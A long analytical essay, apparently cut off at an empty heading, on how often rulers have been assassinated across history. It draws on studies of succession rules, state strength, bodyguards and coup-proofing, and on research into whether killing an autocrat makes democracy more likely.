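| Count | Rulers | Deaths included | Yearly risk | Risk over twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saleh | 69 Roman emperors, to 395 | Murder, suicide, battle | Varies | About 75% |
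| Chen and Lin | 1,948 rulers in China, 1046 BCE–1911 CE | Killings and forced suicides, including those by invaders | 2.9% | 44% |
| Eisner | 1,513 European monarchs, 600–1800 | Murder | 1% | 18% |
| Jones and Olken, 1910s | National leaders worldwide | Assassination outside coups | Nearly 1% | Up to 18% |
| Jones and Olken, early 2000s | National leaders worldwide | Assassination outside coups | Below 0.3% | Below 6% |

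Most rulers did not last twenty years. Chen and Lin's totals imply an average reign of just over twelve years, which is why 35.7% of the rulers they counted died unnaturally, rather than the 44% expected if each had reigned for twenty.

The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the counts use different definitions of "killed". Baten and colleagues apply three definitions to the same 4,066 European rulers, who reigned between 500 and 1900. Of the rulers whose cause of death is known, 11.9% were clearly assassinated. Adding suspicious deaths, such as those in prison, raises the share to 16.8%, and also adding deaths in battle raises it to 22.7%, nearly twice the share under the narrowest definition.

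Chen and Lin's total includes Chinese emperors whose ministers forced them to take poison and kings whom invading armies put to death. Eisner records deaths in battle separately from murders. The treatment of coups matters most when comparing past and present. Rivals who wanted the throne often killed medieval kings, and the historical counts include these deaths. Jones and Olken leave out deaths in coups, the closest modern equivalent, so their figures understate the total danger to a present-day autocrat, whose colleagues may be a greater threat than any lone gunman.

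### Clear succession

The decline within Europe appears within a single series, Eisner's, so differences of definition cannot explain it. He counts 1.1 murders per 100 ruler-years in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. The risk of being murdered during a twenty-year reign therefore fell from about 20% to about 4%. The direction of the trend is clear, although the eighteenth-century figure must rest on only a handful of murders, since Eisner's whole sample contains about 23,000 ruler-years over twelve centuries.

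Eisner linked the decline to firmer rules for transferring power and to the belief that kings ruled by divine right. The historian Sverre Bagge has also connected it with settled succession. In this argument, if nobody knows who will rule next, powerful courtiers have reason to prepare for a struggle, and perhaps to strike first, since the losers may not survive it. But a named heir gains by the ruler's death, and may attract followers who would gain from it too. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, eases both problems because everyone knows who the heir is and he is usually young enough to wait.

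*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It compared primogeniture with election, in which nobles usually chose from within a royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the crown passed to the ruler's brothers before his sons. It counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

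| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Dividing the share of rulers deposed by the average reign puts the yearly risk of deposition at roughly 0.7% under primogeniture, 4% under election and 6% under seniority. Kings under seniority seem to have been even less safe than kings under election, who had no fixed heir. Seniority produces an obvious heir, but one close to the ruler's age, so an impatient heir may be more dangerous to a ruler than an uncertain succession.

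Kings who imposed primogeniture might already have been unusually secure, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared monarchs within the same state before and after its succession rules changed. The risk of deposition was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This is good evidence, though their coding may somewhat overstate the effect. They counted a new succession law only once it had produced an orderly succession and the new monarch had survived a year on the throne. If a king proclaimed primogeniture and rivals overthrew his son within months, the failure would not count against primogeniture. Their figures also cover all depositions, so they cannot show how much of the fall in murders came from succession rules.

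Evidence from elsewhere mostly agrees. Chen and Lin found that Chinese rulers who named a successor were less likely to die unnaturally. The risk was higher for rulers who came to the throne under a regency of ministers and for those whose predecessors had died unnaturally. In Rome, which never had a fixed rule of succession, Ramos and colleagues found that emperors who inherited power tended to last longer than those who seized it or received it from the senate.

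But the heir need not be the eldest son. In *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang calculates that first-born sons succeeded only about 45% of the Chinese emperors who relied on hereditary rule. Emperors could often pick the son they thought most capable, yet they stayed in power about as long as European monarchs did. The key may have been having a recognised heir a generation younger than the ruler, and primogeniture was only one way to get one.

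The European decline also happened partly because the most dangerous thrones disappeared. Kokkonen and Sundell list eleven states that kept election or seniority throughout their existence. None survived to 1800, and foreign powers conquered nine. Of the nineteen states that always practised primogeniture, ten survived, and most of the others merged peacefully with a neighbour through a royal marriage or inheritance. The average European king could therefore have become safer even if no individual kingdom had become safer for its ruler.

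### Stronger states

A second explanation is that states became better at controlling violence. A government that can tax, police and punish makes murder riskier for nobles and gives them less need to settle quarrels by force. To test this over fourteen centuries, Baten and colleagues measured a state's strength by the percentage change in its territory each century, because few tax records survive from the early Middle Ages. Where tax records do exist, states that gained territory also tended to raise more tax per person.

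Rulers of 34 European principalities were killed less often when their territory grew. A one-standard-deviation increase in territorial growth was associated with a fall of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of rulers killed, which averaged 17%. In the thirteenth century, for example, Aragon and Venice held or enlarged their territory and killed few rulers, while Denmark and Bulgaria lost land and killed many. The relationship held after accounting for lasting differences between states, changes common to all of Europe, religion and many other factors. It was strongest between the tenth and fifteenth centuries, absent before that, and weaker afterwards.

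Baten and colleagues do not claim that state strength caused the decline. A king's murder could itself weaken a state, by prompting a neighbour to attack or by destroying the trust nobles needed before they would contribute to a common army. A kingdom defeated in war could also lose its land and its ruler at the same time. Some later evidence fits the idea that weak control encourages killing. *The Rationale of Political Assassinations* (2015), a Combating Terrorism Center report that covers many kinds of political victims, found more assassinations in countries where the government had lost territory to its opponents.

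China is an awkward case for this explanation because its rulers became safer while the state's power to tax declined. Elites deposed about 55% of Chinese rulers around the year 1000 but only 20% around 1800, according to Wang's figures, which are reproduced in *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*. Taxes fell from about 17% of the economy to about 1% over roughly the same period. Wang argues that emperors accepted a weaker state in return for their own safety, since strong and united elites can build an effective government but can also overthrow its ruler. The online comparison casts doubt on whether emperors planned this, and suggests that civil service examinations and the retreat of elite families into local affairs made coups harder to organise. Despite its low taxes, the last dynasty, the Qing, conquered a great deal of territory, so it would count as strong by the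 measure that Baten and colleagues used.

Neither European study measures the other's main factor well, so it is hard to say which explanation accounts for more of the decline. Baten and colleagues control for whether a monarchy was hereditary or elective, but they group primogeniture and seniority together, although Kokkonen and Sundell found a very large difference between them. Kokkonen and Sundell control for state strength mainly through a state's age, which they found was unrelated to the risk of deposition. The case for succession is somewhat stronger, because the comparison within states follows a definite change in the rules and the age gaps fit the proposed mechanism. The two causes could also have reinforced each other, since a king who expects his son to inherit has more reason to build up the state.

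### The return of the risk after 1800

Neither explanation fits the later rise. The peak rate Jones and Olken found, in the 1910s, is about five times Eisner's rate for the eighteenth century, although by then states were much stronger and Europe's remaining monarchies had fixed rules of succession. Some of the difference must arise because Eisner studied European monarchs, while Jones and Olken studied leaders worldwide. But Baten and colleagues also found a sharp rise within Italy in the nineteenth century, in the years before unification.

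The attackers' motives had changed as well. An anarchist shot King Umberto I of Italy in 1900, and a man with no claim to the throne shot King George I of Greece in 1913. Each king's son succeeded him at once, as expected. Clear succession discourages people who want to take the ruler's place, but it does not deter an anarchist. Something else must therefore explain the fall in risk since the 1910s, and the growth of professional bodyguards is an obvious candidate.

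## Rulers killed by guards, courtiers and soldiers

To protect a ruler from attackers, bodyguards must be armed and close to him, which also lets them kill him. Hiring more guards makes it harder for an outsider to reach the ruler, but it also gives more people the opportunity to kill him.

The invented ruler from earlier faces a yearly assassination risk of 0.4% from outsiders and 0.2% from 200 insiders. If he hires a hundred more guards, each as likely to kill him as an existing insider, the risk from insiders rises to 0.3%. The new guards make him safer only if they prevent more than a quarter of the killings that outsiders would have carried out. Four hundred extra guards would add as much risk as outsiders originally posed, so he would be no safer even if they stopped every outsider.

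This arithmetic leaves out the fact that guards also watch one another, so a loyal guard may stop a disloyal one. Much of the history of palace security consists of attempts to make that more likely, or to give guards less reason to turn on the ruler.

An army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to threaten it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the dilemma is less severe than it looks. Officers who overthrow a government must then defeat the enemy the army was supposed to fight, so a stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive. This reasoning applies to officers who want to govern, so it has little force for a bodyguard who wants revenge.

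### Who did the killing

Aristotle thought that both the court and the masses had reason to kill an autocrat. In their record of Chinese rulers, Chen and Lin found that members of the court were far more likely than the masses to be the killers. Peasant uprisings accounted for only 1.4% of the unnatural deaths, or about ten rulers out of nearly 700. Relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies were responsible for the rest.

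Ordinary people may have mattered more than that figure suggests. Chen and Lin also found that rulers were more likely to die unnaturally during droughts, floods and other natural disasters. Hardship may have weakened an emperor's position and given a minister or brother the chance to kill him, even if no peasants took part in the killing.

Eisner sorted the murders of European monarchs into four scenarios, which the University of Cambridge lists in order of frequency. Most often the killers wanted to put a rival on the throne. In 969 the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II was killed in his bedroom by his wife, Theophano, and his chief general, John Tzimiskes, who then took the crown. Murders by neighbouring rulers were the second most common. Peter I of Castile, for example, invited Muhammad VI of Granada to peace talks in 1362 and had him killed. Revenge for a personal wrong ranked third.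 Albert I of Germany publicly insulted his nephew Johann at a banquet in 1308, and Johann and others killed him on the ride home.

Killings by outsiders were the rarest. For example, a member of an angry mob stabbed a Venetian doge to death in 1172, and a madman murdered Yusuf I of Granada in a mosque in 1354.

### Losing power and losing life

Modern dictators also have most to fear from the people around them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined all 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than through natural death or a constitutional process such as an election or hereditary succession. How they fell was clear in 303 cases.

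| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether the insiders were soldiers, ministers or party colleagues. Coups remain the most common way to fall from power, even among leaders who had lasted at least a year.

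Some of the 205 coups left the ruler alive. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and let him live out his life on a pension. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana was abroad when army officers deposed him in 1966, and he settled in exile. Others died, including Sheikh Mujibur Rahman of Bangladesh, whom soldiers shot in his home when they seized power in 1975. Svolik's totals therefore show that insiders are the main threat to a dictator's position, but not how many dictators insiders killed.

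*The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018) reports a similar pattern among 773 non-democratic leaders who took power between 1950 and 2016. Coups removed 149 of them, assassins killed 19, and 378, nearly half, left voluntarily.

Sudduth and Bell also found that leaders who had taken power by overthrowing an entire regime, through a rebellion, a mass protest or a major coup, were much less likely to fall to another movement of that kind, at least in their early years. Their rise had shown rivals how strong their supporters were. But they had no clear advantage against assassins, foreign governments or coups within their own circle. The dataset contains only 43 assassinations and foreign overthrows, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. Still, the result makes sense, because an assassin does not have to defeat the ruler's supporters, and a palace plotter is usually one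 of them.

### Machiavelli on conspiracies

The classic analysis of plots by insiders is *Of Conspiracies*, the longest chapter of Niccolò Machiavelli's *Discourses on Livy*, which he wrote in the 1510s. The Medici had jailed and tortured him in 1513 on suspicion of joining a plot against them. He observed that conspiracies had ruined many more princes than wars had, because few people can make open war on a prince but anyone can conspire against him.

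Most plots nevertheless fail, and Machiavelli thought that the gravest danger comes before the attack. A plotter who needs help can approach the very few people who would die for him or people who are discontented with the ruler. But a discontented man who learns of the plot can report it for a reward, which may end his discontent. Other plotters give themselves away. The day before he was to kill Nero, a conspirator named Scaevinus made his will, freed his slaves and asked a freedman to sharpen a dagger and prepare bandages. The freedman guessed the plan and reported him. Machiavelli concluded that a plot known to more than three or four people was almost certain to be discovered.

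Plotters close to the prince have the best chance of success. A man of low rank cannot easily reach the ruler, and his accomplices soon betray him because he has no rewards to offer them. Machiavelli wrote that, for these reasons, nearly all conspirators had been great men or the prince's intimates.

Machiavelli made an exception for someone who acts alone. Such a person can come from any rank, and no one can betray him because he has told no one his plan. An insider who acts alone has this secrecy as well as a courtier's access to the ruler. But a lone attacker will probably die in the attempt, and few people are willing to accept that. One of Machiavelli's examples is Pausanias, who killed Philip II of Macedon in the middle of a procession with a thousand armed guards. Pausanias was a nobleman whom the king knew and, according to the ancient historian Diodorus, one of the king's bodyguards.

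Machiavelli wrote that people try to kill a ruler because they hate him, because he has injured their property or honour, because they are ambitious, or because they want to free their country. He considered a threat to someone's life more dangerous than any injury, because a person who expects to die has nothing to lose by striking first. The Emperor Commodus supposedly wrote a list of people he meant to execute and left it under his pillow. A boy playing in the room carried it off, and it reached the emperor's mistress Marcia, who found her own name on it. She and two others on the list had Commodus killed that night.

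Ancient historians told nearly the same story about an earlier emperor, Domitian, so the list may be a legend. Machiavelli's account of Caracalla's death follows the same logic. The prefect Macrinus intercepted a letter warning Caracalla against him, and knew that more letters would follow. Caracalla had just put a centurion's brother to death, and Macrinus arranged for that centurion to kill the emperor.

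Machiavelli advised princes to fear the people they had favoured more than the people they had wronged. Favourites have far more opportunities to attack a prince, and he thought the desire for power at least as strong as the desire for revenge. He concluded that a prince should always leave a gap between his own position and that of his friends. The advice is sensible, but Machiavelli's own examples support it only weakly. The Roman favourites he names (Sejanus, Plautianus and Perennis) all failed, and he could think of only one recent favourite who had succeeded. Marcia and Macrinus did succeed, but they acted because they feared for their lives.

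### Four killings

Cassius Chaerea, an officer of the Praetorian Guard, seems to have turned against Caligula out of wounded honour. The emperor mocked him as effeminate and gave him obscene passwords to pass on to his men. In January 41 Chaerea and several fellow officers killed Caligula in a passage of the palace. Chaerea's guard duty had brought him into the emperor's presence daily, which exposed him to the insults and gave him the opportunity to attack.

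President Park Chung-hee of South Korea relied on security chiefs who detested each other. In October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, an old friend who ran the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot Park and his chief bodyguard, Cha Ji-chul, at a private dinner. Kim said at his trial that he had acted for democracy. But he had also been losing Park's favour to Cha, who wanted to treat protesters more harshly, so it is hard to separate Kim's principles from his rivalry with Cha and his fear of dismissal. Rivalry among a ruler's protectors can keep them from combining against him, but here it may have contributed to Park's death.

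In October 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot her in the garden of her residence. Both were Sikhs, and four months earlier she had sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, to drive out armed militants. One of the two had guarded her for years. Officials could not have found his strongest motive when they vetted him, because it came from her later decision to attack the temple. After the attack, officials reportedly moved Sikhs out of her guard, but she had them brought back because Sikhs would have seen the exclusion as a sign that the government distrusted their whole community.

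Laurent Kabila took power in Congo in 1997 at the head of a rebellion and kept some of the boys who had fought for him as bodyguards. One of them, by then a young man, shot him in his office in January 2001. A military court later convicted dozens of people of conspiracy, but the motive is still disputed. Sudduth and Bell use the case to show how an assassin can succeed even when a ruler has strong support. The bodyguard could not have expected to take Kabila's place, so the strength of Kabila's backing gave him no reason to hold back.

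### What loyalty costs

Rulers have looked for guards with nothing to gain from a ruler's death. Foreigners are an obvious choice because they have no relatives at court and little hope of taking the throne. Byzantine emperors employed Scandinavians, and later Englishmen, for this reason. But foreign guards can become a faction of their own once they realise that the ruler depends on them alone. The Abbasid caliphs of Baghdad built up a force of Turkish slave soldiers, who murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861. By 870 Turkish troops had overthrown three of his next four successors, and all three died soon afterwards.

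The later Tang emperors of China tried something similar. After a series of revolts by generals, they gave command of the palace army to eunuchs, who could not found dynasties. But the eunuchs were soon choosing the emperors. The elite deposed five of the twelve late Tang emperors, according to the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*.

Relatives are appealing as guards because they may lose everything if the ruler falls. But they also tend to have the best claim to replace him, and he can't easily refuse to see them. A nephew shot King Faisal of Saudi Arabia at a reception in 1975. The founding emperors of Chinese dynasties seem to have understood this danger. *Determinants of political purges in autocracies* (2020) finds that they were more likely to strip their blood relatives of titles, a mild form of purge. They also purged more people towards the end of their lives,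 which suggests they were trying to protect their heirs.

Some rulers extend the same idea to their whole ethnic group or home region, which gives them a larger supply of guards who would suffer under a successor. But officers from every other group learn that they will never rise very far, and some may decide to overthrow the government.

High pay keeps guards loyal if they expect the next ruler to pay them less. But Roman emperors paid the Praetorian Guard a large bonus on taking the throne, so the guard profited whenever an emperor died. Pertinax, who succeeded Commodus in 193, promised the guardsmen money but also tried to restore discipline. Guardsmen killed him within three months, and the guard then offered the empire to the highest bidder.

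Frequent purges remove people who might be plotting, along with many who are not. They also create the situation Machiavelli warned about, in which each surviving officer wonders whether he will be next. A ruler who keeps replacing his guards may get rid of the ambitious ones, but he will be surrounded by people he barely knows, some of whom had friends among the victims.

### Dividing the armed forces

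Many rulers set several armed forces to watch one another, which the political scientist Erica De Bruin calls counterbalancing. She told Hamilton College, where she teaches, in an interview that the extra force might be a presidential guard, a militarised police or a militia. It must answer to the ruler or a civilian ministry rather than to the army's commanders, and it must have access to the centres of power a coup would target.

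*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) tested this method using data from many countries and sixteen case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had divided their forces, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist rather than because plotters found it harder to coordinate. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

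De Bruin's later book covers 110 countries over fifty years. De Bruin (2021) writes in *6+1 Questions* that when a ruler creates a rival force to counterbalance the army, the army may resent it enough to attempt a coup, and that a coup attempt is more likely to grow into a civil war when a country has several armed forces. A reviewer of the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had found in separate research that counterbalancing did little to prevent coups.

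Whether dividing the forces makes a ruler safer depends on how these effects balance. In an invented example, a ruler has a 4% chance of facing a coup attempt each year, and half of attempts would succeed, so the yearly risk of overthrow is 2%. A new guard that cuts the success rate to 35% lowers the risk to 1.4%. But if creating the guard raises the chance of an attempt to 6% in the first year, the risk that year is 2.1%, slightly more than before. The example shows why a ruler already in trouble may not dare to divide the forces.

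A force that stays close to the leader seems especially useful. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, about half of which succeeded. Other things being equal, plotters had an estimated 56% chance of capturing a leader without a presidential guard independent of the army, and a 28% chance of capturing a leader with one. Attempts that captured the leader had about an 84% chance of success, compared with 25% for those that did not.

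Matthews compared leaders with and without such a guard but left out coups that the guard itself had helped to plan. That was reasonable, because Matthews was asking how well these units defend a leader against other soldiers. The estimates therefore exclude the danger from the guard.

Rival units also protect a ruler less against a single killer than against a coup. Mutinous troops have to agree on a plan, move and win, which gives another unit time to notice and resist, but the men who shot Gandhi and Kabila were already at their posts. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* describes De Bruin's point that rival units such as presidential guards, secret police and militias develop interests of their own over time. A force that a ruler creates to watch the army can therefore become another group he has to satisfy.

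### Keeping the guards content

Unless he replaces his guards with machines, a ruler who uses any of these methods still has to keep his guards satisfied, as Hume's emperor did. According to Svolik, once a ruler cannot survive without soldiers, they can ask for money, independence and influence over policy. Egypt's military came to run a large group of businesses. Uruguay's military gained a formal role in government in 1973, through a national security council that guided a series of docile presidents.

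A ruler can avoid such concessions by keeping the army weak. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who had himself taken power in a coup, kept his army small and poorly equipped. This is practical only for a ruler who does not expect to need soldiers against a mass uprising. Mass protests drove Ben Ali from power in 2011.

Guards can also bring down a ruler by failing to protect him. The political scientist Jack Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear capable armies less because they might stage coups than because they lack a reason to save the ruler. A capable army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers can risk letting the ruler fall. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his forces to disperse the crowds demanding that he resign. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against them. Within three days soldiers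 had arrested him, and they shot him and his wife after a brief military trial. Svolik attributes his fall to a popular uprising, but it depended on the soldiers' refusal to keep suppressing the protests.

Dependence is a stronger check when the people a ruler needs can act together. According to Svolik, a dictator's allies can stop him from taking more power only by threatening to remove him. They can never be sure that a rebellion would succeed, so he may get away with taking a little more than they agreed to. If he does this several times, they may become too weak to threaten him. Svolik expects this to happen rarely, but in many kinds of dictatorship.

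Stalin, his leading example, began as the first among equals and ended with unlimited power over every Soviet official. He died of a stroke and was not killed by his inner circle. Any of his guards, cooks or doctors might in principle have killed him. But a guard could not use that threat to bargain with Stalin, because the guard would have had to reveal it and then survive long enough to carry it out.

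## What happens to a country after its ruler is killed

An assassin removes one person and leaves the rest of the regime in place. Aquinas expected little good to come of this, and some of the killings already described support him. Hippias grew harsher after the attack that killed his brother. In South Korea, General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army within seven weeks of Park Chung-hee's death and stayed in power until 1988. But other cases count against Aquinas's view. Gunmen killed Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, in May 1961, and the country held a free presidential election in December 1962. The army overthrew the winner after seven months in office.

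None of these cases shows what difference the killing made. People may attack rulers more often in troubled countries, and those countries may change their governments even if nobody kills the ruler. Comparing countries where assassins killed the ruler with countries where nobody tried would therefore confuse the effect of the killing with the effect of the trouble.

### Comparing hits with misses

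In November 1939 Adolf Hitler finished a speech in a Munich beer hall earlier than planned and left. Thirteen minutes later a bomb exploded close to where he had been standing. He survived by luck, which had nothing to do with the strength of German institutions or the public mood. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007; final version 2009) used accidents of this kind to measure the effects of assassination. Once an attacker has fired a shot or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. The countries where the leader survived therefore show roughly what would have happened in the others if their leaders had lived.

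Of the 298 attempts in their data, they concentrated on the 251 serious ones, in which the attacker used the weapon, and compared the 59 that killed the leader with the 192 that did not. In symbols, they estimated

yᵢ = α + β·SUCCESSᵢ + γ·Xᵢ + εᵢ

The index *i* stands for a year in which a country's leader faced a serious assassination attempt. The outcome yᵢ records what followed, for example 1 if an autocracy became a democracy and 0 if it did not. SUCCESSᵢ is 1 if the leader died and 0 if the leader survived. Xᵢ covers other known facts about the case, such as the type of weapon, and γ is their influence on the outcome. The constant α is the starting level, and εᵢ covers unmeasured factors. The main estimate, β, is the average difference in outcome between cases where the leader died and otherwise similar cases where the leader survived. Estimating β separately for autocrats and democratic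 leaders shows whether this difference depends on the kind of regime.

The method works only if SUCCESSᵢ is unrelated to εᵢ, which means that hits must not be more common in countries that were about to change anyway. Nobody can prove this, but Jones and Olken compared hits and misses on conditions before the attempt: the country's political system, involvement in war, wealth and population, and the leader's age and years in office. The two groups were similar on most of these measures.

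The checks give stronger evidence that successful and failed attempts happened in similar countries than that similar people carried them out. Insiders are closer to the ruler than strangers are, so they may account for a larger share of the successes than of the failures. If officers or ministers who kill an autocrat also tend to have allies ready to change the system, part of β would reflect who attacked rather than whether the ruler died. Controlling for the type of weapon removes at most part of this problem.

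### After the death of an autocrat

Jones and Olken used the Polity score, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), and counted a country as moving to democracy if its score rose above zero. When assassins killed an autocrat, the chance of such a move by the following year was 13 percentage points higher than when they tried and failed. This is a large effect compared with the background chance of about 4%.

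The second measure was whether later leaders took power under the country's own rules, as when somebody wins an election or a designated deputy steps up, or through a coup or revolt. The share of later changes that followed the rules was 19 percentage points higher after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. A country can hold one election and then slide back into autocracy, as the Dominican Republic did, but the higher share of lawful successions suggests that in many places power had become less dependent on force.

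Killing a democratic leader changed neither measure, as one would expect in a country with clear rules for replacing its leader. Lyndon Johnson took the oath about two hours after John F. Kennedy's death in 1963, and the next election took place on schedule. Americans continued to choose their presidents the same way, though Kennedy's death may have changed American policy a great deal.

The effect on autocracies was still visible ten years later. It is measured as the difference between countries where the autocrat was killed and countries where the autocrat survived, so it would shrink if the second group later became democracies. Assassinations could produce this result even if they only brought forward by a decade transitions that were coming anyway, though a decade would still matter to people living under those regimes.

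A leader's death made fighting more likely to intensify in countries already in a small conflict, while there was some weaker evidence that it brought large wars closer to an end. This is possibly because a leader personally committed to a large war may be the main obstacle to peace, whereas a leader's death in a small conflict mostly encourages rivals to see what they can gain by fighting. But splitting 59 deaths by regime and by level of fighting leaves very few in each group, so these results deserve less confidence than the one on democracy.

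Economic effects are harder to find. Gao (2011), in *Assassination and Economic Performance*, applied the same comparison of successful and failed attempts to growth and investment. Whether an attempt succeeded made no difference to investment and no general difference to growth, though an effect on growth appeared over a two-year window. Gao found some evidence that trade policy changed, but no persuasive evidence that government spending or monetary policy did. A ruler's death therefore seems to affect who may govern more than how the economy runs.

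### The expected effect of an attempt

The 13-point gap compares successful attempts with failed ones, so it doesn't show whether an attempt makes democracy more likely than no attempt. An attacker can't guarantee success, and a failed attempt could leave the country as it was or make it worse, since a frightened ruler may arrest opponents and cancel reforms. If failed attempts do harm, part of the gap comes from that harm rather than from any benefit of successful ones.

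Jones and Olken tried to separate the two. They estimated how likely each country was to see an attempt in a given year, using what was known about it beforehand. They then compared countries that had an attempt with countries that were equally likely to have one but did not. On this comparison, a successful attempt on an autocrat raised the chance of a move to democracy by about 6 points and a failed one lowered it by about 2. Roughly a quarter of serious attempts succeed, so the average effect of an attempt is

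(¼ × 6) + (¾ × −2) = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0

On these figures, the rare large gains and frequent small losses for democracy cancel out, so someone considering killing a tyrant who cares only about democracy would have no reason to expect an attack to help.

This calculation is much less reliable than the main result, which compares successful attempts with failed ones, so that somebody attacked the leader in every country compared. Comparing either group with countries that had no attempt brings back the problem the method was designed to avoid, because attempts do not happen at random. Matching countries on known facts helps, but a dictator may be losing power in ways that no dataset records, and that weakness could both attract an assassin and lead to democracy.

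Suppose that, for such hidden reasons, countries with attempts were already 3 points more likely to democratise than the quiet countries matched to them. Both estimates would then be 3 points too high. The true effects would be +3 for a hit and −5 for a miss, and the average attempt would lower the chance of democracy by 3 points. If the countries with attempts were instead 3 points less likely to democratise, the true effects would be +9 and +1, and the average attempt would raise the chance by 3 points. The gap between a hit and a miss is 8 points in every case because the error shifts both effects equally, but the estimated effect of the average attempt is off by the full size of the error.

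That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 13-point gap in the main comparison, which is another sign that the answer depends heavily on the method. Still, countries do considerably better after a successful assassination than after a failed attempt, and failed attempts are about three times as common.

The calculation excludes plots that the police discover in time. They cannot remove the ruler, but they can still provoke a crackdown. If half of all plots were discovered, only one in eight would kill the ruler. If each discovered plot also did as much damage as a failed attack, the expected effect of starting a plot would be (⅛ × 6) + (⅞ × −2), or −1 point. Both assumptions are guesses, but any discovered plots that do harm will lower the expected effect.

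### How far the result reaches

Some of the 59 dead leaders governed democracies, so the main finding is based on fewer than 59 autocrats. If 40 were autocrats, a 13-point difference would amount to about five countries. The result passed the small-sample statistical tests that Jones and Olken used, but treating a few cases differently could still change its size noticeably.

The most disputable cases are those where it is unclear whether or when a country became a democracy. Gao, Gilbert and Sylwester (2013) re-examined these cases in *The effect of assassinations on political institutions*. The Polity series, which the original study used, fills in scores for years when a country is between two systems. If a country scored −9 before a transition and 2 after it, for example, the series gives the years between scores of −6, −3 and 0, as though the country had democratized steadily. The date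 on which it crosses zero therefore depends partly on how the scores are filled in. Gao and colleagues tried other reasonable classifications, including one from a separate dataset that begins in 1946, and the findings generally held. The findings also held over ten and twenty years, and when the researchers treated long-serving leaders separately.

General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, died in a plane crash in August 1988, and the country elected a civilian government that November. Whether this counts as a case of assassination depends on whether the crash was sabotage, which investigators have never agreed on. According to Gao and colleagues, the researchers behind the original study had their own doubts about counting the case, but their result did not depend on it.

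This re-analysis used the same assassinations, so it tested only how sensitive the finding is to definitions. A replication would need new assassinations, and there have been few since 2004, when the data end. The data also cover several periods when many countries became democracies at once, above all the 1980s and early 1990s. An autocrat's death may do less for democracy when fewer of the people competing to succeed him want elections.

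The exclusion of coups matters just as much. Jones and Olken had good reason to leave them out, because a coup's success depends on planning and support as well as luck. But the 13 points therefore apply only to rulers whose killers do not then govern. Officers who shoot a president and take power have no obvious interest in holding an election.

### Whether the regime depended on the ruler

In *The Political Consequences of Assassination*, Iqbal and Zorn (2008) looked for unrest, instability and civil war after every assassination of a head of state between 1952 and 1997. The effect on instability was greatest where succession was informal and unregulated. According to the *Codebook for democratic instability data*, their data contain one record per year for each of 157 countries. The study therefore compares years with an assassination to ordinary years. It does not use failed attempts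 to estimate what would have happened if the leader had survived, so some of the instability it found may have been under way before the leader died.

In *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026* (2026), the historian Bret Devereaux offers an explanation for the pattern. In a personalist regime, power consists of relationships with one man, and his death dissolves them. Where power belongs to an office, killing the holder has very limited effect because somebody else can take over. Devereaux adds that personalist rulers often avoid naming a successor for fear of creating a rival. This makes the ruler safer but leaves his supporters more exposed when he dies.

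Lee's undergraduate project, *The personalist effect on institutional change after assassinations* (2021), fits this account. It combined the data on successful and failed assassination attempts with a classification of autocracies, and found that killing the leaders of personalist regimes led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy. The result for other autocracies was substantially different. These findings are suggestive at best, because the project split an already small group of assassinated autocrats in two.

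A much larger dataset seems to contradict the finding on democracy. The political scientist Arie Perliger collected 758 attacks on political figures between 1946 and early 2013, which killed 954 people. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Causes and Impact of Political Assassinations* reports that after assassinations of heads of state, countries tended to become less democratic and more violent, but more prosperous. Perliger suggests the prosperity could come from economies opening up once an authoritarian ruler was gone.

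The two studies count different cases and make different comparisons. About 130 of the attacks in Perliger's data, or 17%, targeted heads of state. That is more than twice the number of deaths in the other data, over a period only half as long, so Perliger's definition must include many cases that the narrower study excludes. Perliger's data also combine democracies and autocracies. In the full report, the Combating Terrorism Center places 48% of the killings of heads of state in countries with Polity scores of −6 or lower. Those scores had little room to fall, so the average decline probably came mostly from the other countries. Most importantly, Perliger did not compare successful assassinations with failed attempts. Countries where a head of state is killed are often already becoming more violent, and if that trend continued after the killing, it would look like a result of it. The other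 study's comparison with failed attempts is therefore better evidence of how killing an autocrat affects democracy.

### When dictators die naturally

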